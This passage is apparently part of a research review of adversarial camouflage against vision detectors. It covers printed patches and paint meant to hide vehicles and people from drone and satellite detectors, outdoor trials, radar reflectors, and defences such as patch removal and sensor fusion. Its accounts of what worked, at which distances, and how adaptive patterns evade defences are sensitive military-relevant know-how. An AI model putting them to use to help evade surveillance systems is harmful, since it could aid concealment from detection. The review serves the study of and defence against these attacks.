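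Lou and colleagues also printed five competing patterns, which had left YOLOv3 with scores of 11 to 35 percent in their simulated pictures. On the model car, the scores were 33 to 83 percent. ACTIVE, an older design, removed a little under two thirds of the detector's score in both settings. The design of Liang and colleagues, which had lowered the score to 2 percent in its own simulation, removed 77 percent of the score in the new simulation but only 38 percent on the model car, where the detector still scored 56 percent. Most of that failure came in low light, where the detector scored 82 percent, compared with 23 percent in normal light. Liang also took part in the retest, so a badly copied pattern is an unlikely explanation.

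### Camouflage that blends in

The patterns on these cars are conspicuous, which is a drawback if people are also watching. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, uses an image generator to repaint vehicles in real photographs. The generator either matches a vehicle to its immediate surroundings or makes it look like something common in such scenes, like grass or a roof, while keeping its shape.

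In a white-box attack on aerial pictures from New Zealand, the first approach cut the average precision of Faster R-CNN, an older and widely used detector, from 98 percent to 18 percent, and the second cut it to 28 percent. Conventional patches on the same vehicles left it at 89 percent or higher.

The generator makes a new camouflage for every photograph, fitted to that one view and its light. A vehicle has only one coat of paint, so these scores are closer to an attacker's best case than to a forecast. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not model three-dimensional shape, material or changes of viewpoint. In a small physical test, they projected the camouflage onto 3D-printed models and photographed them with a smartphone, and the detector's confidence clearly dropped. They had computed each camouflage from a photograph of the same models, so the test showed whether it survives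 projection and a second photograph, but not whether it works from other angles.

They also asked people which of three methods best matched the vehicle to its surroundings or to the chosen reference. Their own method won in 53 percent of cases for surroundings and 85 percent for the reference. These results measure resemblance and are weak evidence of whether a soldier would overlook the vehicle.

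The Fraunhofer study, *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, restricts the attacker more tightly. It scatters 256 points over a pattern, gives each a colour from a fixed camouflage palette, and gives every pixel the colour of its nearest point. The optimiser can only move the points. The optimised clothing more than halved YOLOv10's score on rendered people. When the researchers pasted the same kind of pattern as an ordinary patch onto people in real photographs, the score fell only from 45 percent to between 39 and 42 percent.

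Changing a single colour in the palette could move the detector's score by up to 17 percentage points, so faded cloth or badly mixed dye might undo part of the effect. The researchers say they do not claim physical stealth, and they leave printing, colour calibration and the folding of real garments to later studies. They also note that the people in their test pictures are large and near the centre, unlike a soldier seen from a drone.

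### Whether newer detectors resist better

Much of this work computes patterns on YOLOv3 (2018) or Faster R-CNN (2015). An army buying a detector today would probably choose a newer one. Several studies tested whether their patterns transfer to newer models, and the results differ widely.

| Study | Computed on | Tested on | Score without the pattern | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | YOLOv3 | YOLOX | 74% | 3% |
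| Lou and colleagues | YOLOv3 | PVT | 73% | 25% |
| Lou and colleagues | YOLOv3 | GLIP | 94% | 67% |
| Lou and colleagues | YOLOv3 | DINO | 90% | 74% |
| *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* (aerial pictures) | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 | 97% | 32% |
| *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* (aerial pictures) | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 | 95% | 19% |
| *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* (aerial pictures) | Faster R-CNN | ViTDet | 98% | 34% |

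GLIP and DINO, two large general-purpose models, resisted far better than the rest. None of the nine patterns that Lou and colleagues tried brought either of them below 67 percent. This is the strongest evidence that newer models are safer, but all nine patterns were computed on YOLOv3, a much older model. The experiment does not show how well GLIP and DINO would resist patterns computed on them directly. ViTDet, which uses a transformer, a newer network design than that of Faster R-CNN, scored 34 percent against a camouflage made for another model, but only 11 to 14 percent against camouflage computed on ViTDet itself.

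Newer YOLO versions were not reliably harder to fool. YOLOv8 did worse than YOLOv5 on the aerial pictures but better on everyday photographs. In *VFACamou*, clothing designed using Faster R-CNN hid simulated people from YOLOv8 in 66 percent of cases and from YOLOv9 in 56 percent, but from the older YOLOv3 in only 40 percent. The Fraunhofer patterns reduced the performance of the large version of YOLOv9 by 18 percentage points and that of a small version by 50, which put them among the most and least resistant models, respectively.

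The choice of substitute model also changed the result. When *VFACamou* computed the clothing on YOLOv8 instead, the clothing hid people from YOLOv9 in only 14 percent of cases, although the two detectors are closely related. An attacker who chooses a substitute for its similarity to the target could therefore choose badly.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that patches made for a task other than object detection lowered the mean average precision of YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 by only 3 to 4 points. Faster R-CNN, an older detector, lost just as little, so the newer models were no more resistant. Adding natural image noise to the patches lowered each detector's score by another 13 to 18 points, but the comparison does not include noise without a patch, so the noise alone may have caused most of that drop.

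Transformers also seem vulnerable to attacks made without knowledge of their internals. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports strong suppression of YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and substantial suppression of YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The attacker in that study could adjust the patch using the detector's scores, which a truck crew cannot read from an enemy drone.

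The Carnegie Mellon researchers also asked models that can answer questions about pictures whether an aerial picture contained a vehicle, and the camouflage reduced their accuracy from 96 to 11 percent. A general-purpose model that checks a detector's output could thus miss the same vehicle, at least if the camouflage fits the picture as closely as it did in this experiment.

### Between the screen and the object

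A simulator can show the same car thousands of times, in the same light and at the same distance, with and without a painted pattern. Because only the paint changes, researchers could trace a failure to uncovered tyres or show that shuffling a pattern's pixels removes most of its effect. Outdoors, the light changes as the sun moves between drone flights, so separating such causes would require many more flights.

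Simulation gives researchers this control, but it also limits what the optimiser can learn. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) points out that the renderer's ability to reproduce real scenes largely sets the upper limit on an attack's performance. The detector may also need to be adapted to the simulator. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), a study of driving systems that combine several cameras, the researchers first retrained their target models on 500 simulated samples. A model retrained in this way is not quite the same as the one that would run in a vehicle.

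Printing alone can remove most of an adversarial patch's effect. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared patches inserted digitally with the same patches printed as stickers. YOLOv3's average confidence was 0.96 without a patch, 0.55 with the digital patch and 0.88 with the sticker. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 0.98, 0.77 and 0.93. The stickers kept about a fifth of the digital effect on YOLOv3 and a quarter on Faster R-CNN. The patches were made with older attack methods. A pattern computed with expectation over transformation should lose less of its effect, but the model cars show that it can still lose a good deal.

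Tests on scale models use real ink, light and lenses, but they don't reproduce real distances. Lou and colleagues photographed their model car from 20 to 50 centimetres away, which corresponds to 5 to 12 metres for a full-sized vehicle. To imitate a drone 100 metres away, they would have needed to place the camera about 4 metres from the model, and the test would still have lacked haze, vibration and dust. At the vehicle distances in the TNO recordings, a painted pattern might cover only a few pixels.

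The published results may also overrepresent successful attacks. Zhang and colleagues reproduced many academic attacks but failed to reproduce some, and concluded that parts of the literature probably show hand-picked examples. In digital tests, their own patches cut detection to nearly zero on all three detectors that they later tested outdoors with printed patches and a Jeep.

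## Outdoor trials with printed patterns

Few researchers have filmed printed patterns outdoors from above. *CBA* (2023), a study of attacks on aerial detection, describes such physical work as somewhat scarce, and most of the evidence still comes from two trials with full-sized vehicles. Researchers in Adelaide greatly reduced a detector's confidence scores for cars, while RAND's researchers in California barely affected the detection of a Jeep.

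### Patches on and around cars

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues tried to hide cars from a YOLOv3 detector they had retrained on about 20,000 overhead pictures of cars. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

The researchers had full knowledge of the detector and computed their patches using pictures of the same two sites. As they did so, they randomly varied the patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast, a form of expectation over transformation. One design was a paper sheet for the car's roof, 1.19 by 0.84 metres. The other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around the car. A driver could park inside this pattern without altering the vehicle.

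In digital tests, the researchers pasted a patch into a picture and measured the average objectness reduction rate, which is the percentage drop in a car's objectness score, averaged over all cars. Outdoors, they could not film exactly the same frame with and without a patch, so they used the objectness score ratio instead. This is a car's average objectness score over all frames with the patch divided by its average over all frames without it. A ratio of 1 means the patch had no effect, and a ratio of 0.25 means it cut the car's average score by three quarters.

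| Site, patch and conditions | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof patch, moving | 0.34 | 0.29 | – |
| Side street, roof patch, parked in sun | 0.25 | 0.29 | – |
| Side street, roof patch, parked in shade | 0.26 | 0.20 | – |
| Side street, strips on the ground, parked in sun | 0.43 | 0.75 | – |
| Car park, roof patch, parked in sun | 0.51 | 0.75 | – |
| Car park, roof patch, parked in shade | – | – | 0.21 |

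The patches lowered the score by 25 to 80 percent. On the side street, the roof patch worked on both cars, whether they were moving or still. Results varied much more in the car park. The only car in the shade there was also the only blue one, and its score was already lower without a patch, so the effect of the light cannot be separated from that of the car.

Two patches can have the same ratio even if a detector would report the car more often with one than with the other. Suppose a car scores 0.9 in every frame without a patch, and the detector's threshold is 0.5. If a patch lowers the score to 0.45 in every frame, the ratio is 0.5 and the detector never reports the car. If a patch lowers the score to 0 in half the frames and leaves it at 0.9 in the rest, the ratio is the same, but the detector reports the car half the time. Du and colleagues therefore also measured the normalised detection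 rate, which is the share of frames in which the score reaches the threshold with the patch, divided by the same share without it. This rate would be 0 for the first patch and 0.5 for the second.

The outdoor trial had no printed random pattern for comparison. In the digital test for the car park, a random pattern on the roof lowered objectness by 51 percent and the computed one by 88 percent. Outdoors, the computed patch lowered the scores of the grey and white cars there by only 49 and 25 percent, so a printed random pattern might have done as much. The side street results are better evidence that computing the pattern made a difference. A random roof pattern lowered objectness there by 29 percent in the digital test, while the computed patch lowered it by 66 to 80 percent outdoors.

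### On the roof or on the ground

In the digital test for the side street, the ground strips did better than the roof patch, but outdoors the roof patch did better. Woo and Lee (2026) examined this reversal in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They ran new digital tests, but their outdoor results are those of Du and colleagues, whom they cite in the results table. All the ratios and frame counts match, so the two papers report only one outdoor trial.

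The digital tests used the same kind of detector, which had a mean average precision of 56 percent without a patch.

| Position of the patch | Objectness reduction, random pattern | Objectness reduction, computed pattern | Mean average precision, random pattern | Mean average precision, computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 29% | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| Ground, three strips round the car | 21% | 86% | 27% | 7% |
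| Ground, two sides only | 16% | 67% | 40% | 11% |

The three strips reduced objectness the most, by an average of 85.51 percent. The roof patch did slightly better by mean average precision, so even the digital ranking depends on the measure.

The choice of measure also affects a finding about weather. Judging by objectness, both teams report that simulating rain, fog and snow during the computation made patches weaker. But in all of Woo and Lee's comparisons, the detector's mean average precision was lower against patches computed with simulated weather, which means those patches were stronger by that measure. For the roof patch, the score was 4 percent with simulated weather and 6 percent without it.

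Woo and Lee suggest that the strips act through the car's surroundings. The strips' effect would then depend on the road surface, the shadows and the gap between strip and car, all of which a digital test holds fixed. A roof patch moves with the car and stays in view. This explanation is plausible, but the outdoor comparison covered only two cars, both parked in the sun.

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World*, are more optimistic about patterns that leave the target uncovered. They report strong results in real scenes and good transfer between aerial detectors. Such patterns are practical for an attacker because one prepared parking place could work for any vehicle, though only while it is parked there.

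### A Jeep in the desert

Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler round a property in the Californian desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the same trial, though it can look like a second one because Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where one author worked, lists the paper separately. Both texts describe the same Jeep, drone photographer and three training sets, and all five of the paper's authors also wrote the RAND report.

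The drone recorded 22 video sequences, most of them at 400 feet. The researchers attacked versions of Faster R-CNN that they had trained on satellite pictures, on aircraft pictures and on drone pictures of a Humvee, a US military vehicle. They printed patches up to 4 feet (1.2 metres) square, fixed some to the Jeep and laid others along its route. Bright sun caused glare, and the Jeep threw up dust.

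Before the outdoor trials, the researchers pasted the patches into test images from each training set. The table gives the mean average precision for the larger of the two patch sizes.

| Detector trained on | No patch | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Pictures taken from aircraft | 45% | 27% | 0% |
| Drone pictures of a Humvee | 71% | 71% | 2% |

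All three detectors ended near zero, but only the result for the model trained on pictures taken from aircraft clearly shows that the patch hid vehicles. The satellite model hardly worked even without a patch. For the Humvee model, average recall, which measures the share of real vehicles that a detector finds even at low confidence, fell only from 77 to 73 percent. The patch had filled the pictures with false boxes, but the detector usually still found the Humvee. For the model trained on pictures taken from aircraft, recall fell from 62 to 1 percent.

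The two accounts differ on how completely the patches failed outdoors. According to Zhang and colleagues, the patches disturbed the boxes at low altitude. At 100 feet, two of the models drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. Above roughly 100 feet, the disturbance stopped because the camera could no longer record the pattern clearly. Hartnett and colleagues could not find a single frame in which a patch worked as intended, by causing both false detections inside the patch and missed objects near it. Both accounts can be true, since drawing a second box on the Jeep does not hide it. Neither text gives an outdoor detection rate, so the size of the effect below 100 feet is unknown.

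The researchers checked whether they had printed the patches badly. When they photographed a patch close up with a phone, the satellite model detected many objects that were not there. A patch pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. But in a phone picture of the Jeep with several patches on it, the patches produced no false detections. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the patches' size in the image.

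### How many pixels a patch covers

A pattern can affect a detector only if the camera records it. At 0.3 metres per pixel, the resolution of the satellite images in the Jeep trial's training data, a patch one metre wide spans about three pixels. The whole pattern is reduced to about ten pixels, each averaging the colours in the area it covers. At one centimetre per pixel, the same patch is 100 pixels wide and covers 10,000 pixels, enough to show a detailed pattern.

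The researchers computed one patch as a square of 160 by 160 pixels in the satellite pictures, which at 0.3 metres per pixel is 48 metres wide on the ground. They printed it 1.2 metres wide, one-fortieth of that width. In a digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5 percent of its size was enough to remove its effect.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker would plausibly need patches at least as large as football fields to evade distant surveillance. They did not build one, but the arithmetic gives about that size. The 160-pixel patch would cover a little under half of an American football field, and a 320-pixel patch at the same scale would cover about 1.7 fields. But the estimate takes the patch's size in pixels as given. In the TNO study of parked aircraft, a patch covering only 4 percent of the box around the aircraft nearly eliminated detection in digital tests. A patch designed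 for its target may therefore need far fewer pixels, though three are probably too few for any design.

The number of metres per pixel depends on the camera's lens as well as its height. Apart from the effects of haze and vibration, a high aircraft with a long lens can record as much detail as a low drone with a cheap camera. The extra detail makes both the vehicle and the patch clearer to the detector. The limit of about 100 feet therefore applies to one camera and one set of patches, and it could be quite different for another drone.

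The viewing angle matters too. Zhang and colleagues compare their trial with an aircraft at 25,000 feet that watches a target 250 kilometres away. Its camera would see the vehicle's roof at an angle of less than 2 degrees, so a patch one metre long lying flat on the roof would look at most about 3 centimetres tall. A better lens would not help the attacker much, so the pattern would have to be on the vehicle's side.

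### Real inks and real clothes

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tests how much a printer's colours limit an attack. The researchers printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found the results about 46 percent less colourful than requested. They then computed two patches with the same settings, one from an idealised set of colours and one from colours the printer could produce, and pasted both onto vehicles in simulated aerial pictures.

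They measured the attack success rate, the share of vehicles that a model found in the clean picture but missed in the patched one, and subtracted the rate for an ordinary decal of the same size. The printer's colours made the attack stronger against three of six models that assign a class to every pixel, and weaker against two of four object detectors. The exact hues mattered more than how colourful the palette was. The Fraunhofer researchers found much the same when they swapped the colours of their clothing patterns.

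Neither patch did much against the four detectors. The raw success rates were 3 to 7 percent, and the ordinary decal accounted for about a third to nine tenths of each rate. The computed pattern never added more than 2.6 percentage points. This makes the lack of a random patch in the Adelaide trial more serious.

In the simulation, a patch could also quickly become less effective as the camera rose. Against one of the pixel-labelling models, with the camera looking almost straight down, the success rate fell from 69 percent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. It also fell as the view became more slanted, reaching zero beyond 60 degrees from the vertical.

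Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal as well, but tested it on die-cast model vehicles at scaled distances. The attack failed in all 21 usable pairs of photographs. This result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13.3 percent, since an attack with that rate would still fail 21 times in a row in one test out of twenty. The attack had succeeded 12.1 percent of the time in simulation, so the test was too small to show whether printing made it less effective. The researchers make no claim about full-sized vehicles outdoors.

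*VFACamou* reports an outdoor trial with a person instead of a vehicle. The person wore a long-sleeved shirt and trousers printed with the pattern, and a drone filmed the wearer while posture, angle and distance changed. The success rate is the share of video frames in which the detector does not find the person. The paper reports a strong effect on five detectors, but it gives the outdoor rates only in a chart and does not state the drone's height, its distance or the number of frames. The success rate also counts any frame in which the detector would have missed the person anyway, and the paper gives no outdoor rate for ordinary clothes for comparison.

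Scale also mattered in the digital tests of the clothing. Faster R-CNN missed the simulated person in 93 percent of cases when the researchers had computed the pattern for several apparent sizes, but in only 59 percent when they had not. The simulated cameras pointed 2 to 18 degrees below the horizontal, which fits a low drone some distance away. The researchers did not include the view from a drone directly overhead.

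### Why the two vehicle trials disagree

The measurements do not support the explanation that the Jeep's patches were too small or the drone too high. The Jeep's largest patch, at about 1.5 square metres, stopped having any effect at about 30 metres. The roof patch in Adelaide was smaller, at one square metre, but worked at 40 metres, and on some cars at 60.

| | Adelaide | California |
|---|---|---|
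| Pictures used to compute the patch | The same two sites | Public and older data sets |
| Variation simulated during the computation | Size, angle, brightness, contrast | None, except size for one patch |
| What the computation aimed for | A low objectness score for the cars | As many detector errors as possible |
| Detector | YOLOv3, retrained on overhead cars | Faster R-CNN, in several versions |
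| Outdoor measure | Average objectness | Whether frames showed the intended errors |

The first row probably matters a great deal. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable patch for each of 24 simulated pictures, and each patch hid its vehicle. A single patch for all vehicles, heights and positions hid the vehicle in 10 of the 24. The Adelaide patches had to work at one site from roughly one height. The Jeep's patches were made from pictures of other places and had to work against a drone that climbed, descended and followed the vehicle through trees and open ground.

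The patterns were also computed for different purposes. In California, the patches drew false detections onto themselves. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that such a patch makes little sense on a vehicle it is supposed to hide, because it replaces one detection with several in the same place. If it worked, it would have attracted attention to the Jeep. They put it there for convenience, so they could film it against many backgrounds.

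They also left out most of the random variation that usually helps a pattern work outdoors. They varied the size of one patch between half and double and saw no improvement, but that range is small compared with a 40-fold reduction in printing.

The choice of detectors also weakened the trials. The satellite model often classified the Jeep as a building even without a patch, and two of the models had not been trained on desert images. Hartnett and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that many real users will also run lightly adapted models in unfamiliar places. That is a fair point, but it is hard to measure a patch's effect with a detector that already misclassifies the vehicle.

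Finally, the two teams measured success differently. In the Adelaide car park, the patch reduced the white car's objectness score by a quarter. If the car originally scored 0.9, its average would fall to about 0.67. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would probably still report it in most frames, so the patch would have failed by the standard of the Jeep trial.

### Which distances RAND's conclusion covers

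Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. They argue that these attacks require too much knowledge of the target model and are too hard to deploy, and that simpler ways of hiding objects are often cheaper and more effective.

The conclusion is well founded for satellites and high-flying aircraft whose images have a scale of around 0.3 metres per pixel, because it follows from the pixel arithmetic regardless of how well the researchers made their patches. It applies better to patches than to paint. A truck 8 metres long spans about 27 pixels at that scale, so a pattern over its whole surface gives the camera much more to record than a sheet on the roof. Neither vehicle trial tested a pattern that covered the whole vehicle.

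The conclusion is much weaker for small drones. Zhang and colleagues write that a mobile vehicle cannot feasibly carry an effective patch on its roof, but in Adelaide, roof patches cut moving cars' objectness scores by about two thirds at 40 metres. An attack drone closing to short range passes through the distances at which the patches had some effect in both trials. But the Adelaide researchers knew the detector's parameters and the site in advance, which a truck crew would not. Their result shows what is possible at 40 to 60 metres under conditions that favour the patch's user, and nobody has repeated it with an unknown detector.

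The claim about simpler methods is also untested. Hartnett and colleagues say that patches should be compared with ordinary camouflage and decoys, but they left this comparison to later work. A net would probably hide a parked Jeep better than their patches, which did not hide it at all. It is less clear whether a net would also do better than the Adelaide patch, and a net is hard to use on a moving car.

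Hartnett and colleagues state their result more cautiously than the RAND report does. They tried one attack method, trained each model for at most eight hours on a single graphics processor, and do not claim that every physical attack on overhead detection would fail. They suspect that far greater resources would still not produce a patch that works across a wide range of conditions, but they call this conjecture. The RAND report also limits its conclusion to hiding and leaves decoys to later research. A decoy would not have the same problem of scale, because a full-sized dummy vehicle covers as many pixels as a real one at any distance.

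## Experiments on countermeasures: retraining, extra sensors and tracking

A defender who has found an enemy pattern can photograph it, label the pictures correctly and retrain the model on them. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this helps in a radar simulation, where the attacker used metal reflectors instead of printed patches.

### Retraining on a known attack

Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a flight path into one detailed image, in which strong echoes appear as bright spots. A corner reflector, a cheap metal shape with three faces at right angles, sends the radar pulse back towards its source. A reflector only a foot (30 centimetres) wide can have a radar cross-section, or apparent size to the radar, of 500 square metres, which is enough to obscure objects next to it.

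The researchers used MSTAR, a public set of US Air Force radar images of ten types of military vehicle, in a version that places the vehicles in larger landscapes. They trained a detector to find each vehicle and classify it by type, then calculated the echo of a foot-wide reflector and added it to the images digitally.

| Test images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of the vehicles | 32% |
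| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of the vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

Bright spots elsewhere in the scene did not disturb the detector, so an attacker can't protect a convoy by scattering reflectors around it. When the researchers tried every position for three reflectors on a few images, the most harmful arrangement put all three close to a single vehicle.

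Retraining recovered 24 of the 25 lost points, but the reflectors in the retraining images apparently had the same size and position as those in the test. The model may have learned to recognise a vehicle from what remains visible around the reflector's bright spot, or it may have learned that a bright spot marks a vehicle. In the second case, a few reflectors in an empty field could now produce false positives. Testing the retrained model on such a field would show which it learned, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test. They also did not try larger reflectors, which they expect could obscure a scene completely, and retraining can't help once the image no longer contains the vehicle's echo.

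Retraining also can't begin until somebody notices the attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a fix takes days to weeks to develop and hours to install, while the time to discovery depends on luck and on how often people check the system's output. Both sides in Ukraine are already in a cycle of repainting and retraining.

A defender could prepare several models in advance and switch when an attacker steals one. Zhang and colleagues tried this with their CIFAR-10 classifier by dividing the training data among three models. Under the same black-box attack, each labelled 10 to 12 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with 18 percent for one model trained on all the data. The reserve models are weaker than the one they replace unless the owner has extra data.

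### Finding a patch and removing it

Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and adds a program that searches each image for a patch, blacks out or repaints the area, and passes the cleaned image to the detector. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. In the main test, they pasted patches onto pictures of people. The table shows five of the defences. The worst case is the lowest score for any combination of attack and detector.

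| Defence | How it finds a patch | Average precision, mean | Average precision, worst case | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31% | – | – |
| NutNet | Looks for areas unlike ordinary images | 77% | 56% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | Divides the image into segments and compares them | 76% | 41% | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | Uses a detector trained on patches | 76% | 47% | 0.46 s |
| LGS | Smooths areas with abrupt pixel changes | 72% | 30% | 0.83 s |
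| SAC | Uses a segmentation model trained on patches | 61% | 21% | 0.04 s |

The best defences restored much of the detector's performance, but speed is a problem. Video at 30 frames a second leaves 0.033 seconds to process each frame. Even SAC took longer than that on the researchers' hardware, and a drone's computer would probably be slower.

The researchers also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres. Most defences that had done well in the digital tests also did well on these photographs. PAD was an exception because it often mistook people for patches and removed them from the picture, which produced the false negatives it was meant to prevent.

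Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, designed a small network for drones that tries to reconstruct the part of the vehicle under the patch. They trained it on aerial pictures with ordinary textures pasted on them instead of adversarial patches. They then tested it with seven detectors and patches that covered 20 percent of each vehicle's bounding box. The share of vehicles that the patches hid fell from 84 to 59 percent, and processing time rose by about 4 percent.

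With no defence in place, a plain grey patch of the same size hid 53 percent of the vehicles. The network therefore removed most of the advantage of computing a pattern, but the detectors still missed more than half of the vehicles. The physical test used 1:50 scale toy vehicles, and the paper shows a single example of the result but gives no success rate.

Both kinds of program rely on the pattern covering a limited area. If a truck has computed camouflage on every side, blacking out the pattern also removes the truck, and little bare surface is left to reconstruct it from.

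### The next pattern

Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that patterns unlike their training textures would probably escape the defence. Zheng and colleagues measured this kind of gap by retraining three patch finders on a large new collection of patches, then testing them on five types of patch from the collection and two types they had left out. The table shows one of the five familiar types and both new ones.

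| Average precision for people, before → after retraining | One familiar type | First new type | Second new type |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 52% → 72% | 4% → 71% | 34% → 64% |
| Adyolo | 67% → 72% | 18% → 22% | 8% → 38% |
| NAPGuard | 84% → 86% | 52% → 73% | 50% → 71% |

A varied collection clearly helped against new patches, but how much depended on the defence. Adyolo remained almost useless against the first new type. NAPGuard did much better but scored 13 to 15 points lower on the new types than on the familiar type in the table. All of these were computed patches on people, so the results are weak evidence of how the defences would handle zebra stripes on a truck.

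Defenders can also harden the detector itself through adversarial training, which means generating attacks during training and teaching the model to answer correctly despite them. *IPG* (2025), a study of how to produce training patches efficiently, explains why this takes so much computation for detectors. An object can appear anywhere in an image, so there are too many possible placements to compute a new patch at every training step. *PBCAT* (2025) adds that training on patches alone does not generalise well to other physical attacks.

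Some defences carry a mathematical guarantee against every possible pattern, but only if the patches stay within an assumed size and number. Paint covering a whole vehicle would exceed that size. In the benchmark, two of these defences scored 68 to 71 percent against a single patch, while NutNet, which has no guarantee, scored 86 to 87 percent.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows that a system uses a patch finder can optimise the pattern both to lower the detector's score and to trigger the patch finder as little as possible. Zheng and colleagues found that such adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. SAC failed easily, and LGS, which looks for abrupt pixel changes, was vulnerable to smoother patches.

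Other defences held up better, for two reasons. PAD relies on a large, complex model and DIFFender includes random steps, so an attacker has trouble calculating which changes to a patch would help. This protection may disappear if someone finds a better way to calculate them. Zmask and Jedi detect properties that patches seem to need to work, such as unusually strong responses inside the network, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. This is a sounder basis for a defence, but Zmask and Jedi scored only 57 and 59 percent in the ordinary test.

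*DisPatch* (2025) reports better results for a defence that removes patches with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The attacker in its tests knew both the detector and the defence. With the defence running, mean average precision stayed above 90 percent against one adaptive attack and above 84 percent against another. As the attacker put more weight on evasion, the defence found fewer patch areas, but the detector's score remained stable, perhaps because the better-hidden patches were also less harmful. *PBCAT*, however, reports that defences without adversarial training can fail against strong adaptive attacks. A good result against an adaptive attack is less convincing if little effort went into the attack, and the people who design a defence usually design the attack as well.

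### Several image scales

Hartnett and colleagues found that a patch lost its effect when they shrank it by about a tenth. Zhang and colleagues propose using this weakness by running detectors on enlarged and reduced copies of each image and combining the results. They expect that a patch might fool the detector at some scales but almost never at all of them, though they report no test of the idea.

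The defence should work best against patches optimised for one size. The clothing patterns in *VFACamou* were much more effective when optimised for several apparent sizes, and an attacker who expects rescaling would do the same. Enlarging an image also cannot recover detail that the camera did not record. Each extra scale requires another run of a detector and adds another chance of a false positive.

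Where this is too expensive, Zhang and colleagues suggest using a single model that recognises vehicles at the smallest possible size in the image. The camera can then stay further away, so the attacker needs a larger patch. The method would help less against paint covering the whole vehicle, because the painted area is always as large in the image as the vehicle.

### Combining sensors

Paint that hides a truck from a camera leaves its radar echo unchanged, so adding radar can help detect it. How much radar helps depends on how the system combines its sensors. In a hypothetical example, three sensors each detect a truck 90 percent of the time and falsely report one in 5 percent of empty scenes, with independent errors. An attacker then blinds one sensor completely.

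| Rule for reporting a truck | Truck found, no attack | Truck found, one sensor blinded | False report from an empty scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two sensors agree | 97% | 81% | 0.7% |
| Any one sensor is enough | 99.9% | 99% | 14% |

The second rule protects better against hiding, but it produces about 20 times as many false reports for people to check, and a decoy has to fool only one sensor.

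Real sensors are not independent. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the Uber test car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the three failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash and discarded her previous positions each time, so it could not predict her path. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system keep a running record of objects and match new detections to it regardless of class. Nobody attacked the car, but a pattern that makes a detector alternate between "truck" and "bus" could cause the same failure in similar software.

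Many newer systems merge the data from all sensors in a single network instead of having the sensors vote. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed one sensor at a time in five models that combine camera and radar. Moderate disturbances of the camera image severely reduced performance, and the intact radar data did not compensate. Disturbing the radar had much smaller effects. They attribute the difference to the models' heavy reliance on the camera. Because they used blur and lens distortion instead of adversarial patterns, the study does not measure the effect of painted patterns.

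### Patterns for more than one sensor

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes 3D-printed objects with which Cao and colleagues fooled both camera and lidar in 2021, a year before Zhang and colleagues wrote that adversarial attacks were limited to one type of sensor. It also describes a single object with which Li and colleagues attacked camera, lidar and radar in 2024. These objects work through their shape, which all three sensors record. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, considers attacks on the fusion step itself relatively under-explored.

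A flat print can also affect both visible-light and thermal cameras. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses colours that absorb different amounts of sunlight, so the pattern warms unevenly and shows up in a thermal image. The researchers photographed printed colours with both kinds of camera, trained a small network to predict the thermal image from the colours, and optimised one pattern for both cameras. In digital tests against YOLOv5, it hid 69 percent of vehicles from the visible-light detector and 74 percent from the infrared one. A pattern computed without the thermal prediction hid 41 and 21 percent, and single-colour boards never hid more than 11 percent.

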